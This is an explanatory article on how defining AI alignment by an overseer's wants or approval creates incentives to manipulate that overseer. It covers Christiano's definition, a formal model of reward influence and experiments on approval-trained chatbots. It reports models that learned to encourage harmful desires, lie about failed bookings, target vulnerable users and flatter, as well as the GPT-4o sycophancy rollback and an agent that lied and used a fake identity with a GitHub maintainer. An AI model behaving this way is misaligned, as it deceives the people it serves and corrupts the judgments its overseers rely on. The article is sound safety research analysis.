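# Overseer manipulability: the flaw in defining AI alignment by what a human wants or approves

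## What it means to define alignment by an overseer's wants or approval

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend, want or value. Researchers roughly agree on this but disagree about what exactly the system should match. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six proposed targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what someone's choices suggest they like), informed preferences, interests and values. Most of these depend on a particular person or group, the overseer, whose wants or approval define what the AI should do. Some authors use operator, user or principal for much the same role.

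The approach is appealing because an overseer can say what they want or approve of, even though people disagree about what is good. But a capable AI can change an overseer's wants and judgments, so it could meet the definition by manipulating the overseer instead of helping them.

### Christiano's definition

A much-discussed definition of this type comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems from human feedback while leading alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2018 he wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He repeated the idea in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, using the more specific name "intent alignment".

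Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. He still counts the assistant as aligned if they misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee an action's bad side effect, because alignment describes the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability. An assistant who learned everything there is to know about H would make fewer mistakes and so be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned.

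Christiano adds that he means the definition *de dicto*, not *de re*. In his example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Read *de re*, "A is trying to do what H wants" means that A is trying to get oranges, the thing H in fact wants, which is false. The *de dicto* reading is that A is trying to do whatever H wants, which is true even though A is mistaken about what that is. So on Christiano's definition, the AI that buys apples is aligned.

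The same reading applies to whether A should have asked first, since H presumably has wants about that too. An aligned A would weigh how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. It could misjudge this too and still be aligned.

This definition is deliberately narrow. An aligned AI must try to do the right thing by H, but nobody has to work out beforehand what the right thing is. Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, and thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than the word "trying".

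### Why define alignment relative to a person

The alternative to defining alignment by an overseer's wants or approval is to write down what the system should do, but nobody has managed to write down everything people care about. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, concludes that people struggle to state their goals correctly or fully, and that stating values or preferences directly is no easier.

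Partial lists do not work well either. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that the model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even in unusual cases where it does the person no good would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They keep a few fixed prohibitions and otherwise prefer judgment to rules.

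Giving the system instructions one at a time avoids the need for a complete list, but the system still has to interpret them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants an agent that takes instructions extremely literally. It is better for the system to follow what the speaker intended, but intentions can be faulty, and in unforeseen situations the speaker may not have a well-formed intention. These problems are reasons to define alignment by what the person wants or approves of rather than by what they said.

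In a more ambitious version of the idea, the AI starts out uncertain about its target and learns it by watching what people do, so the designers don't have to fix the target in advance. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what someone intends or values. The paper also denies that human values supply a single, unchanging target.

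Deferring to people's preferences is close to a default in the field. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Their sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of them about training from human feedback, so it probably tilts somewhat towards preferences. Companies' documents also refer to what people want, though less directly. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them and the person's long-term wellbeing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes models that follow the letter and spirit of instructions and, when instructions conflict, give precedence to whoever has more authority.

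### Three readings of "wants"

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. An assistant trying to do "what Alice wants" now has to decide what that phrase means.

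Aligning an AI with Alice could mean aiming it at what she wants at this moment, such as fast food. It could also mean aiming it at what she would want under better conditions, for example if she had the relevant facts and had taken time to think. Different ways of idealising her wants may give different answers. A third possibility is aiming it at what is good, whether or not Alice would ever want it. People who think there are facts about what is good that don't depend on anyone's attitudes can take this third reading literally.

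Christiano drew these same distinctions in the discussion that followed his definition. He said that by "want" he meant some idealisation that is hard to define, not the first reading. He argued that ordinary English already works a little like this. If a helper tries to get you what you want, but fails to mention something that would have completely changed your mind, we would normally say that the helper made a mistake. He also thought the second and third readings were fairly close for his purposes. Wei Dai, a researcher who argued with him at length, did not accept that they were.

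There are good reasons to avoid the first reading. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, where an adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to fit their circumstances. People also click on links that do them no good and reflect nothing they value. A mild idealisation is already used in practice. Askell and colleagues accept a user's reliance on Claude when the user would endorse that kind of reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be content never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to become a better programmer may not endorse the same reliance.

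The first reading, however, has the large advantage of being measurable. Alice can report what she wants now, but nobody can observe what she would want if she had all the facts and unlimited time to reflect, and there is no agreed way to measure what is good. When engineers need a number to train a system on, they tend to base it on something a person actually did or said.

### Approval and the training signal

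Engineers usually collect approval, which differs from wanting. A person can want something whether or not anyone ever acts on it. Approval is a judgment about a particular thing, made at a particular time and based on what the person can see. What people want and what they approve of often differ. Alice may want an accurate summary of her blood tests but approve of an inaccurate one because she cannot tell the difference. Christiano defined an agent's whole task by approval in an earlier proposal, in which the agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. More commonly, approval enters through training, and a few terms from reinforcement learning help explain how.

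Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by scoring what happens. At each step the system, or agent, is in some state, takes an action and ends up in a new state. A *reward function* gives each such step a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and training adjusts the policy so as to increase the total reward it can expect. If R is the reward function, s a state and a an action, that total is

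R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The number of steps in this sum is the *horizon*. An assistant with a horizon of one step counts only the reward for its next reply. With a horizon of several hundred steps, a reply that earns little today can still be worth giving if it leads to high rewards next month.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not specify where the rewards come from. In a game they might be points. A chatbot has no built-in score, but developers can create one from human feedback. They start with a language model that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues, which, as Smart and colleagues note, does not by itself make the model safe or good at any given task. People then compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. The developers fit a reward function that predicts these preferences, and use reinforcement learning to move the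 model's policy towards answers that score well. Some methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward function, and developers increasingly use another language model in place of the human judges.

A model could earn excellent ratings under this procedure without trying to do what people want, which is what Christiano's definition requires. The ratings are a training signal that records what certain people preferred among the answers they saw, and these people may be paid annotators who will never use the product. Christiano warned against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, but few humans try to maximise it.

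The definition of alignment and the training signal can fail separately. A system might score well in training but be trying to do something other than satisfy people. Or training might work as planned and produce a system that does pursue people's satisfaction, and the outcome then depends on whether their satisfaction was the right goal.

### How the assistant satisfies Alice

Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story along the second of these lines. Suppose that her assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and that during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant then maximises her satisfaction by setting aside her original request, calming her down and supporting her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by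 this outcome when she made the request.

Here the reward is Alice's later satisfaction, and the horizon is long enough to include the period after the soothing has worked. The assistant has learned that it can raise its reward by changing what Carroll and colleagues call Alice's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in her that affects how she evaluates what happens. It may be enough for the soothing to convince her that the risk is small, or just to stop her feeling anxious about it, without changing her deepest values.

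The AI that bought apples failed because it had a false belief about H, which better information would have fixed. Alice's assistant can fail without being mistaken about anything, and understanding Alice better would, if anything, help it find the words that calm her fastest.

The *de dicto* reading does not by itself rule out A changing what H wants. Suppose A brings home apples, then discovers that H wants oranges. A can go back to the shop or talk H into liking apples. If "what H wants" means whatever H wants once A has finished, both options satisfy H's wants equally well, and talking H into liking apples also saves A a second trip.

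Christiano could naturally reply that people have wants about how their own wants should change, and that H would presumably rather not be talked out of oranges for the assistant's convenience. An AI trying to do what H wants, in the idealised sense Christiano intended, would take that into account and go back to the shop. This seems right about what a decent assistant would do, but it leaves two difficulties. A person's wants about how their wants should change are also part of their cognitive state, so a sufficiently persuasive AI might change those too. And a training signal built from Alice's reported satisfaction doesn't reflect these wants unless she complains, which the soothing makes less likely.

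Forbidding the assistant from affecting Alice at all would not help much either. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in changing the people who use them. It is therefore useful to call any change that an AI causes in its overseer's cognitive state *influence*, and to reserve *manipulation* for illegitimate influence. People disagree about which influence is illegitimate, and Alice's testimony does not settle the question, because she might have called the soothing manipulation beforehand but endorses it afterwards.

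Christiano raised a closely related worry in the interview with Filan, although he classed it as a risk similar to misalignment rather than as misalignment itself. He was concerned that whole societies' views about what is good could shift as AI systems take over more of the thinking. If those views shift for the worse, he said, "you're sort of by construction now happy with where you are", and nobody is outside the process to notice the mistake and suggest another try.

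## How such a definition rewards changing the overseer

Alice's assistant soothed her because soothing raised its reward. Her story is one case of a general argument with four premises:

1. The AI's score depends on a judgment that someone makes after the AI has acted.
2. The AI's actions can alter that judgment.
3. The system, or the process that trains it, can find actions that alter the judgment favourably.
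4. Nothing else in the objective outweighs what those actions gain.

If all four hold, the behaviour that scores best includes changing the judge. Nobody has to give the system a goal of persuading people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, considers in *User maximization* (2016) an AI whose designers ask it to choose the policy that makes it most likely to carry out the user's instructions. If the formula for this objective treats the instructions as a variable rather than a constant, the designers have in effect asked the AI to get easier instructions out of the user. In a companion entry, *User manipulation*, he argues that some incentive of this kind arises by default whenever an AI's goal requires steps that involve its users or programmers.

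### Removing the premises one at a time

If the designers collect the person's judgment beforehand and hold it constant, changing the person's mind no longer affects the score, so the AI loses its most direct reason to do it. The AI may still change the person as a side effect, or because an outcome that scores well under the original judgment requires the person to change.

An AI gains nothing by trying to change the judgment it is scored on if it cannot affect that judgment. A chess program scored under the rules of chess, for example, cannot change what counts as checkmate by making a move. Human overseers' judgments are rarely this fixed. Carroll and colleagues expect most AI systems that interact with people to affect those people's preferences, whether or not anyone intends it.

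A system might also be too weak to find the actions that would change its overseer, or might never try them during training. This protects the overseer only while the system stays weak. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which understands someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to that person. Such knowledge also makes an assistant useful, so developers have reasons to supply it. The system doesn't need to understand how persuasion works, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

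The remaining option is to count influence against the AI. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the system estimates a person's well-being and tries to improve it, but the person's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, limit which policies it may use. These limits can include how far it may shift what the person believes or cares about. If the limits are right and the system keeps to them, the argument that the definition rewards changing the overseer fails. The hard part is then specifying which changes the limits should forbid.

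*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that an AI whose reward includes human feedback could force people to give positive feedback, and that one whose reward includes signs of happiness could modify people to show more of those signs. Better measurement of approval would expose the coercion, because people who approve under duress still privately disapprove and would say so if asked freely. But it would only confirm the approval of someone whose mind the AI had changed, because that person approves sincerely.

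### A decision model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process* or MDP, has one reward function that stays the same throughout. Their *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, also lets the person doing the evaluating change. It has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
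- Θ is the set of cognitive states θ the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the AI takes action a when they are in s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person, when in cognitive state θ, would assign to a step from s to s′ by way of a. There is one such function for each θ.

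The AI can influence the person because the transition rule T lets the person's next cognitive state, θ′, depend on the AI's action, a. This influence can change the score because two cognitive states may assign different rewards to the same step.

Informally, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if applied to the person in state θ. It therefore reflects moods, mistakes and weaknesses as well as considered preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose this reading because they doubt that anyone could recover a person's one "true" reward function, if such a thing exists. But they assume that the designer knows every R_θ and all of T, which is far more than any real developer knows. The difficulties below would therefore remain even if developers could predict people perfectly.

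A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the horizon. The cognitive state θ is used to judge every step, even those at which the person is in a different state. The choice of policy is easy when one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Otherwise the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*, and what the AI should do depends on which cognitive state is used to judge it.

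To pick a policy anyway, the designer needs a utility function U(ξ) that scores a whole trajectory ξ, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. Choosing U means deciding which self's evaluation counts for each step.

Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer who has chosen U can always convert the problem to an ordinary MDP by treating θ as part of the state, provided the state also records everything that has happened so far. But the conversion doesn't help with choosing U. Someone who puts θ into the state and evaluates each step by the current θ has already chosen a particular and risky objective.

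The model also needs a baseline, because influence is a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. It uses the do-nothing policy. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on) under that policy. Any policy that produces a different distribution *influences the reward*. An objective U creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal for U influences the reward. There is therefore no such incentive if doing nothing is also optimal.

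An objective creates an "influence incentive" if the behaviour that scores best under it changes people, whatever the agent is aiming at. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour changes the person, that objective creates an influence incentive, even though the agent gains nothing from the change itself.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

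The paper's main example concerns Bob, who starts out with no taste for conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can expose him to them or do nothing. Exposure puts him in the cognitive state θ_influenced, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing returns him to θ_natural. The outside world has only one state, so only Bob's cognitive state can change.

Bob gives each exposure a reward of −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. The payoffs for leaving him alone come from a companion example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. In it, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. Leaving her alone earns 10 when she is tired, but −100 when she is energised, because she then wants the nudges.

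With these numbers, Bob's case is normatively ambiguous because no policy suits both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped believing them.

An obvious compromise is to let Bob judge each step as he is at the time, and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. Over three steps it is

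U_RT(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃)

and over H steps it has H terms of the same form. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks pursue something close to it, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

With a horizon of one step, exposing Bob earns −100 and leaving him alone earns 10, so the AI leaves him alone. With two steps, the first exposure earns −100 but changes Bob so that he gives the second one +100. The total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone twice. With three steps, exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, and is the best policy. Mixed policies, such as waiting one step before starting, do worse.

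| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | 300 |

The exact reward for leaving natural Bob alone matters little. If it were 0 instead of 10, the two policies would tie at two steps, and there would be no influence incentive because doing nothing would still be among the best policies. At three steps, influencing Bob earns more as long as the reward for leaving him alone is below 33⅓. The gap then widens quickly. With the original reward of 10, influencing Bob earns 800 over ten steps, and leaving him alone earns 100.

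Bob hates the first exposure, and his objection lowers the AI's total by 100. But under real-time reward, later gains can offset that loss, and over three steps they exceed it.

Carroll and colleagues argue against one possible defence of real-time reward, that if turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, natural Bob should give it a reward low enough to cancel all the later gains. They say this lets natural Bob set his numbers strategically, in response to those of influenced Bob. Influenced Bob could then raise his own, and the two would never settle on final numbers. Adding up the rewards also assumes that 100 points from one self are worth as much as 100 points from another, which philosophers and economists dispute.

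The defender could instead accept the result, since influenced Bob is very pleased with what he sees. But another of their examples is harder to accept. A person in his original state rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and in his influenced state he rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by the same margin at every step. Yet over three steps, the best policy for real-time reward is to influence him twice and then stop, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving him alone earns 15. The AI acts against what both selves prefer because the influenced self rates both options higher.

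Diana's case is a reason not to treat every incentive to influence someone as a fault. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so maximising real-time reward leads to nudging her for the same reason it leads to exposing Bob. Many people would think the trainer was doing Diana a favour, though others would find it paternalistic. The formal structure doesn't determine which reaction is right in either case.

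### Letting the last self judge everything

People often judge better in hindsight. Someone who resented their piano lessons at ten may be grateful for them at thirty, and the later view seems better informed. That is the case for *final reward*, in which the cognitive state at the end of the trajectory evaluates every step. For three steps the formula is

U_FR(ξ) = R_θ₃(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₃(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₃(s₂, a₂, s₃)

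and for H steps θ_H takes the place of θ₃ throughout.

Under final reward, manipulating Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one step. The AI shows him a conspiracy theory, and he gives it +100 because he judges the exposure only after he has come to believe the theory. Under real-time reward, he judges each exposure with the mind he had just before it, so natural Bob always judges the first one and gives it −100. The AI then needs more time to make up that loss.

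Final reward resembles some common training practice. When annotators compare a language model's answers, they judge each one after reading it, in whatever state of mind it has left them. If every word counts as a step, the annotator judges all the steps from that final state of mind. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of a preference change. They say that if the whole answer counts as one step, the procedure looks more like maximising only the next reward. Either way, if the annotator is not the user, the direct incentive is to influence the annotator.

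### Why long horizons favour influence

Bob's numbers are invented, but under real-time reward the result doesn't depend much on them. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a class of finite, deterministic DR-MDPs. The person has two cognitive states, θ_original and θ_influenced, and starts in θ_original. The AI can reach a state where an influencing action is available. Only that action moves the person to θ_influenced, and the person never moves back.

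To compare policies over long periods, the theorem uses the average reward per step. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the value that the average real-time reward approaches, over ever longer horizons, when the AI follows policy π starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state just after the influencing action. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ_influenced) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_original) > ε

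where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never influence the person, and ε is a positive number. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

If the AI can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. The number of steps needed to influence the person and the reward lost along the way don't grow with the horizon. The extra reward afterwards does grow, by more than ε per step on average, so it eventually exceeds the loss. Because the model is finite, a single horizon can be long enough for this to hold against every non-influencing policy.

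The same reasoning gives Bob's three steps. The first exposure earns 110 less than leaving him alone, and each later one earns 90 more, so it takes two later exposures to recover the loss. The theorem itself doesn't cover Bob, because he goes back to his natural state whenever the AI stops, but it would cover a version of him who could not go back.

Influence remains the better policy at long horizons only if its gain lasts. In a different example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then 1 less at each later step, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy at horizons from 6 to 15 steps and the worse one from 16 onwards. Failing the theorem's condition does not guarantee safety, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, raise reward immediately and are worthwhile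 only at short horizons.

The theorem also does not establish whether the change is bad. A tutor whose pupil comes to love mathematics could satisfy its condition if the pupil enjoys later lessons more than they would have enjoyed anything else the tutor could offer.

### An agent that tries to do what the person wants

Bob's AI maximises the sum of its evaluations, whereas the AI in Christiano's definition is trying to do what H wants. If H would rather not be talked out of wanting oranges, an agent sincerely trying to do what H wants would not manipulate H's judgment, even if doing so would bring it more approval later.

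Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a version of this reply. He uses *corrigible* broadly, for an AI that helps people stay informed, keep control and correct its mistakes. He considers an agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent itself. Such an agent switches off when the overseer presses the off button, because the overseer prefers this at that moment. It avoids deceiving the overseer for the same reason.

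In the concrete version, the agent considers an action a and predicts how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did a?" Christiano argues that if the agent is considering a precisely because it is manipulative, it should have little trouble predicting that the overseer would object. In Bob's case, the agent predicts the answers of natural Bob, before any exposure. He would rate the exposure −100 and being left alone 10, so the agent leaves him alone. At the next step it predicts the same answers and does the same, however many steps lie ahead.

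Both agents give the same weight to Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories. The agent that maximises real-time reward deliberately creates a later Bob whose approval outweighs that dislike, while Christiano's agent doesn't count the later Bob's approval. So the reply works only if the person objects to manipulation and the agent consults that objection before acting, without trading it off against approval that the action would produce. "What H wants" has to mean what H wants now, or some idealisation of it that the agent cannot shift. Otherwise the agent could still satisfy H by talking H into liking apples.

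The agent also has to recognise when a plan it is considering is manipulative. Christiano thinks a rough model of people is enough for this. *Act based agents* gives the extreme example of an agent that needs only the vaguest understanding of humans to guess that they would not approve of it killing the user. Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that such predictions look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano answers that judging whether a plan misleads someone is objectively easier than inventing a deceptive plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive strategically should also be able to tell that it is doing so. He adds that more capable agents will predict their overseers better.

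This seems convincing for deliberate deception, but less so for Alice. Her assistant may have learned that soothing words work without ever representing them as misleading, in which case it isn't considering them *because* they are manipulative. If it asked her "how happy would you be if I reassured you?", she might well say she'd be happy. She would object to the pattern over several months, which a question about the next message doesn't mention. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* counts "moral or psychological errors" among the mistakes an aligned AI can make. An AI that sincerely tries to do what Alice wants has no incentive to change her, but it could still do so by mistake, in ways she would have rejected.

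Finally, the reply works only if developers can build such an agent. Christiano says that his argument mostly concerns situations like those in training, and that a learned predictor of people's objections could fail elsewhere. His preferred remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for cases that make the system fail and training on them. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), which looks back at his programme, says the idea that such agents would do only what their supervisors want "sounds much simpler than it is".

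An agent that sincerely tries to help and one that maximises approval may behave alike and earn the same ratings when neither can influence its judges. If they can influence the judges before being rated, the approval-maximiser scores higher, and training on those ratings will favour it.

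## Evidence that trained systems influence the people who judge them

If training on ratings favours systems that change their raters, three things should be true of actual systems and actual people:

- Training on approval favours behaviour that raises ratings without serving the person.
- AI systems change what people believe or want.
- People whom a system has changed then rate it more highly.

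Experiments support the claims about training and influence, but each experiment usually supports only one of them. The claim about ratings is the least tested, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

An assistant can get high ratings without influencing the people who judge it, by agreeing with opinions they already hold. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users, flatter them or validate what they have done. But agreement may also influence people by making them surer of themselves.

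A system can change people whether or not training rewarded the change. An assistant that earns approval by agreeing could make its users more stubborn over time, even if stubborn users rate it no higher than others do. Their stubbornness would then be a side effect. The formal influence incentive covers both rewarded changes and side effects.

### Training on approval

The earlier work was on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products people see. Krueger and co-authors (2020), Carroll and co-authors (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used simulations to study how a recommender that learns from users' reactions can come to change those users.

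Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took the question to chatbots. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play its users. The simulated users rated the conversations, training made the approved replies more likely, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. There were four settings:

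- *Therapy talk.* Users describe a harmful desire and approve when the chatbot supports it. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Political questions.* Users reveal their opinions in the way they ask. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.
- *Booking.* The chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to put the user off the trip.
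- *Advice on an action.* Users are unsure whether to do something harmful. If they go ahead, they have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The original model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, and the training method could reach the harmful replies only through random variation in what the model wrote.

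In the therapy and political settings, the model gave a single reply to a user whose wishes the simulation had already fixed, so it learned to flatter those wishes rather than change them. The booking lie did change the user, by giving them a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the model persuaded the user and then received higher ratings. But the higher ratings were part of the simulation's design, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Their experiment is good evidence that training will produce models that exploit raters like these, but it can't show how many real people resemble them.

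A model may learn to manipulate users even when few of them reward it. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their backgrounds, encouraged only them, and replied appropriately to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

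The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing safety data into the training examples improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the examples. They also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

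The experiment is also relevant to Christiano's view that an agent clever enough to manipulate someone should be able to tell that it is doing so. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the reasoning almost always described the harmful reply as good for the user. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answers. Still, if training can distort a model's account of its own plans this way, its prediction of whether the user would object is a weak safeguard.

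Experimental evidence from chatbots does not yet support the formal argument's prediction that longer horizons make influence more attractive. In the experiment, training over as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method being unstable at long horizons, and they still expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

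The best-known case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

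OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, followed the users' feedback and released the model.

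OpenAI therefore went wrong twice by relying on approval, first in training the model and then in deciding to release it. But OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it had made several changes at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. It also did not report whether the update had changed anyone's opinions or wishes. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

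*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives cleaner evidence about cause because it reports a live test that randomly assigned users to one of three versions of a chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each version. The versions differed in how much weight training gave to predicting whether users would leave a "Love" reaction. More weight brought more Love reactions. The most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which the paper classes as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. So approval training can produce unhelpful behaviour with real users, although this result is not evidence that the users themselves had changed.

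Developers usually combine user ratings with other signals, which can reduce the effect. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out replies that confirm a user's false beliefs or take over the user's personal decisions. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the reward model pick the best from increasingly large groups. If the reward model favoured the harmful replies, it would have picked them more often as the groups grew, but their frequency neither rose nor fell much. This reward model did not encourage replies that undermine the user's judgment, but it did little to prevent them.

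### Sycophancy in recent models

Perez and co-authors described sycophancy in language models in 2022, and a 2023 paper led by Mrinank Sharma found that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user. When Williams and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, it was still unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models first learn to predict.

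Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. These models are now old, since they were tested between March and August 2025, according to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

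In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied four versions of a newer but small model, GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy above agreement (the "objective" version), and two were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. They ran standard tests on each version and then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the versions.

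| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges | Discussions that changed the person's opinion rating | Discussions that strengthened it | Discussions that lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| No special instructions | 50% | 60% | 38% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 39% | 26% | 10% |

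Without special instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would average 50%. It also gave many wrong answers when users kept pressing for them. All four versions scored 53 or 54% on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so differences in knowledge don't explain the differences in their behavior. The objective version's results indicate that a developer can remove much of this sycophancy with a written instruction, but they don't show whether training on approval caused it.

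### Christiano's warning

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he told the audience that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on the lectures, part of the warning was that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them.

His example was a safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code to the software site GitHub to further its assigned task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent lied about what it had done and used a fake identity to make the request look reasonable.

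This is a serious case of an AI trying to change a person's judgment. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the task, and Field does not suggest that the maintainer's opinion determined the agent's score. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that models will deceive people to complete a task than for the narrower claim that training on approval teaches models to influence their judges.

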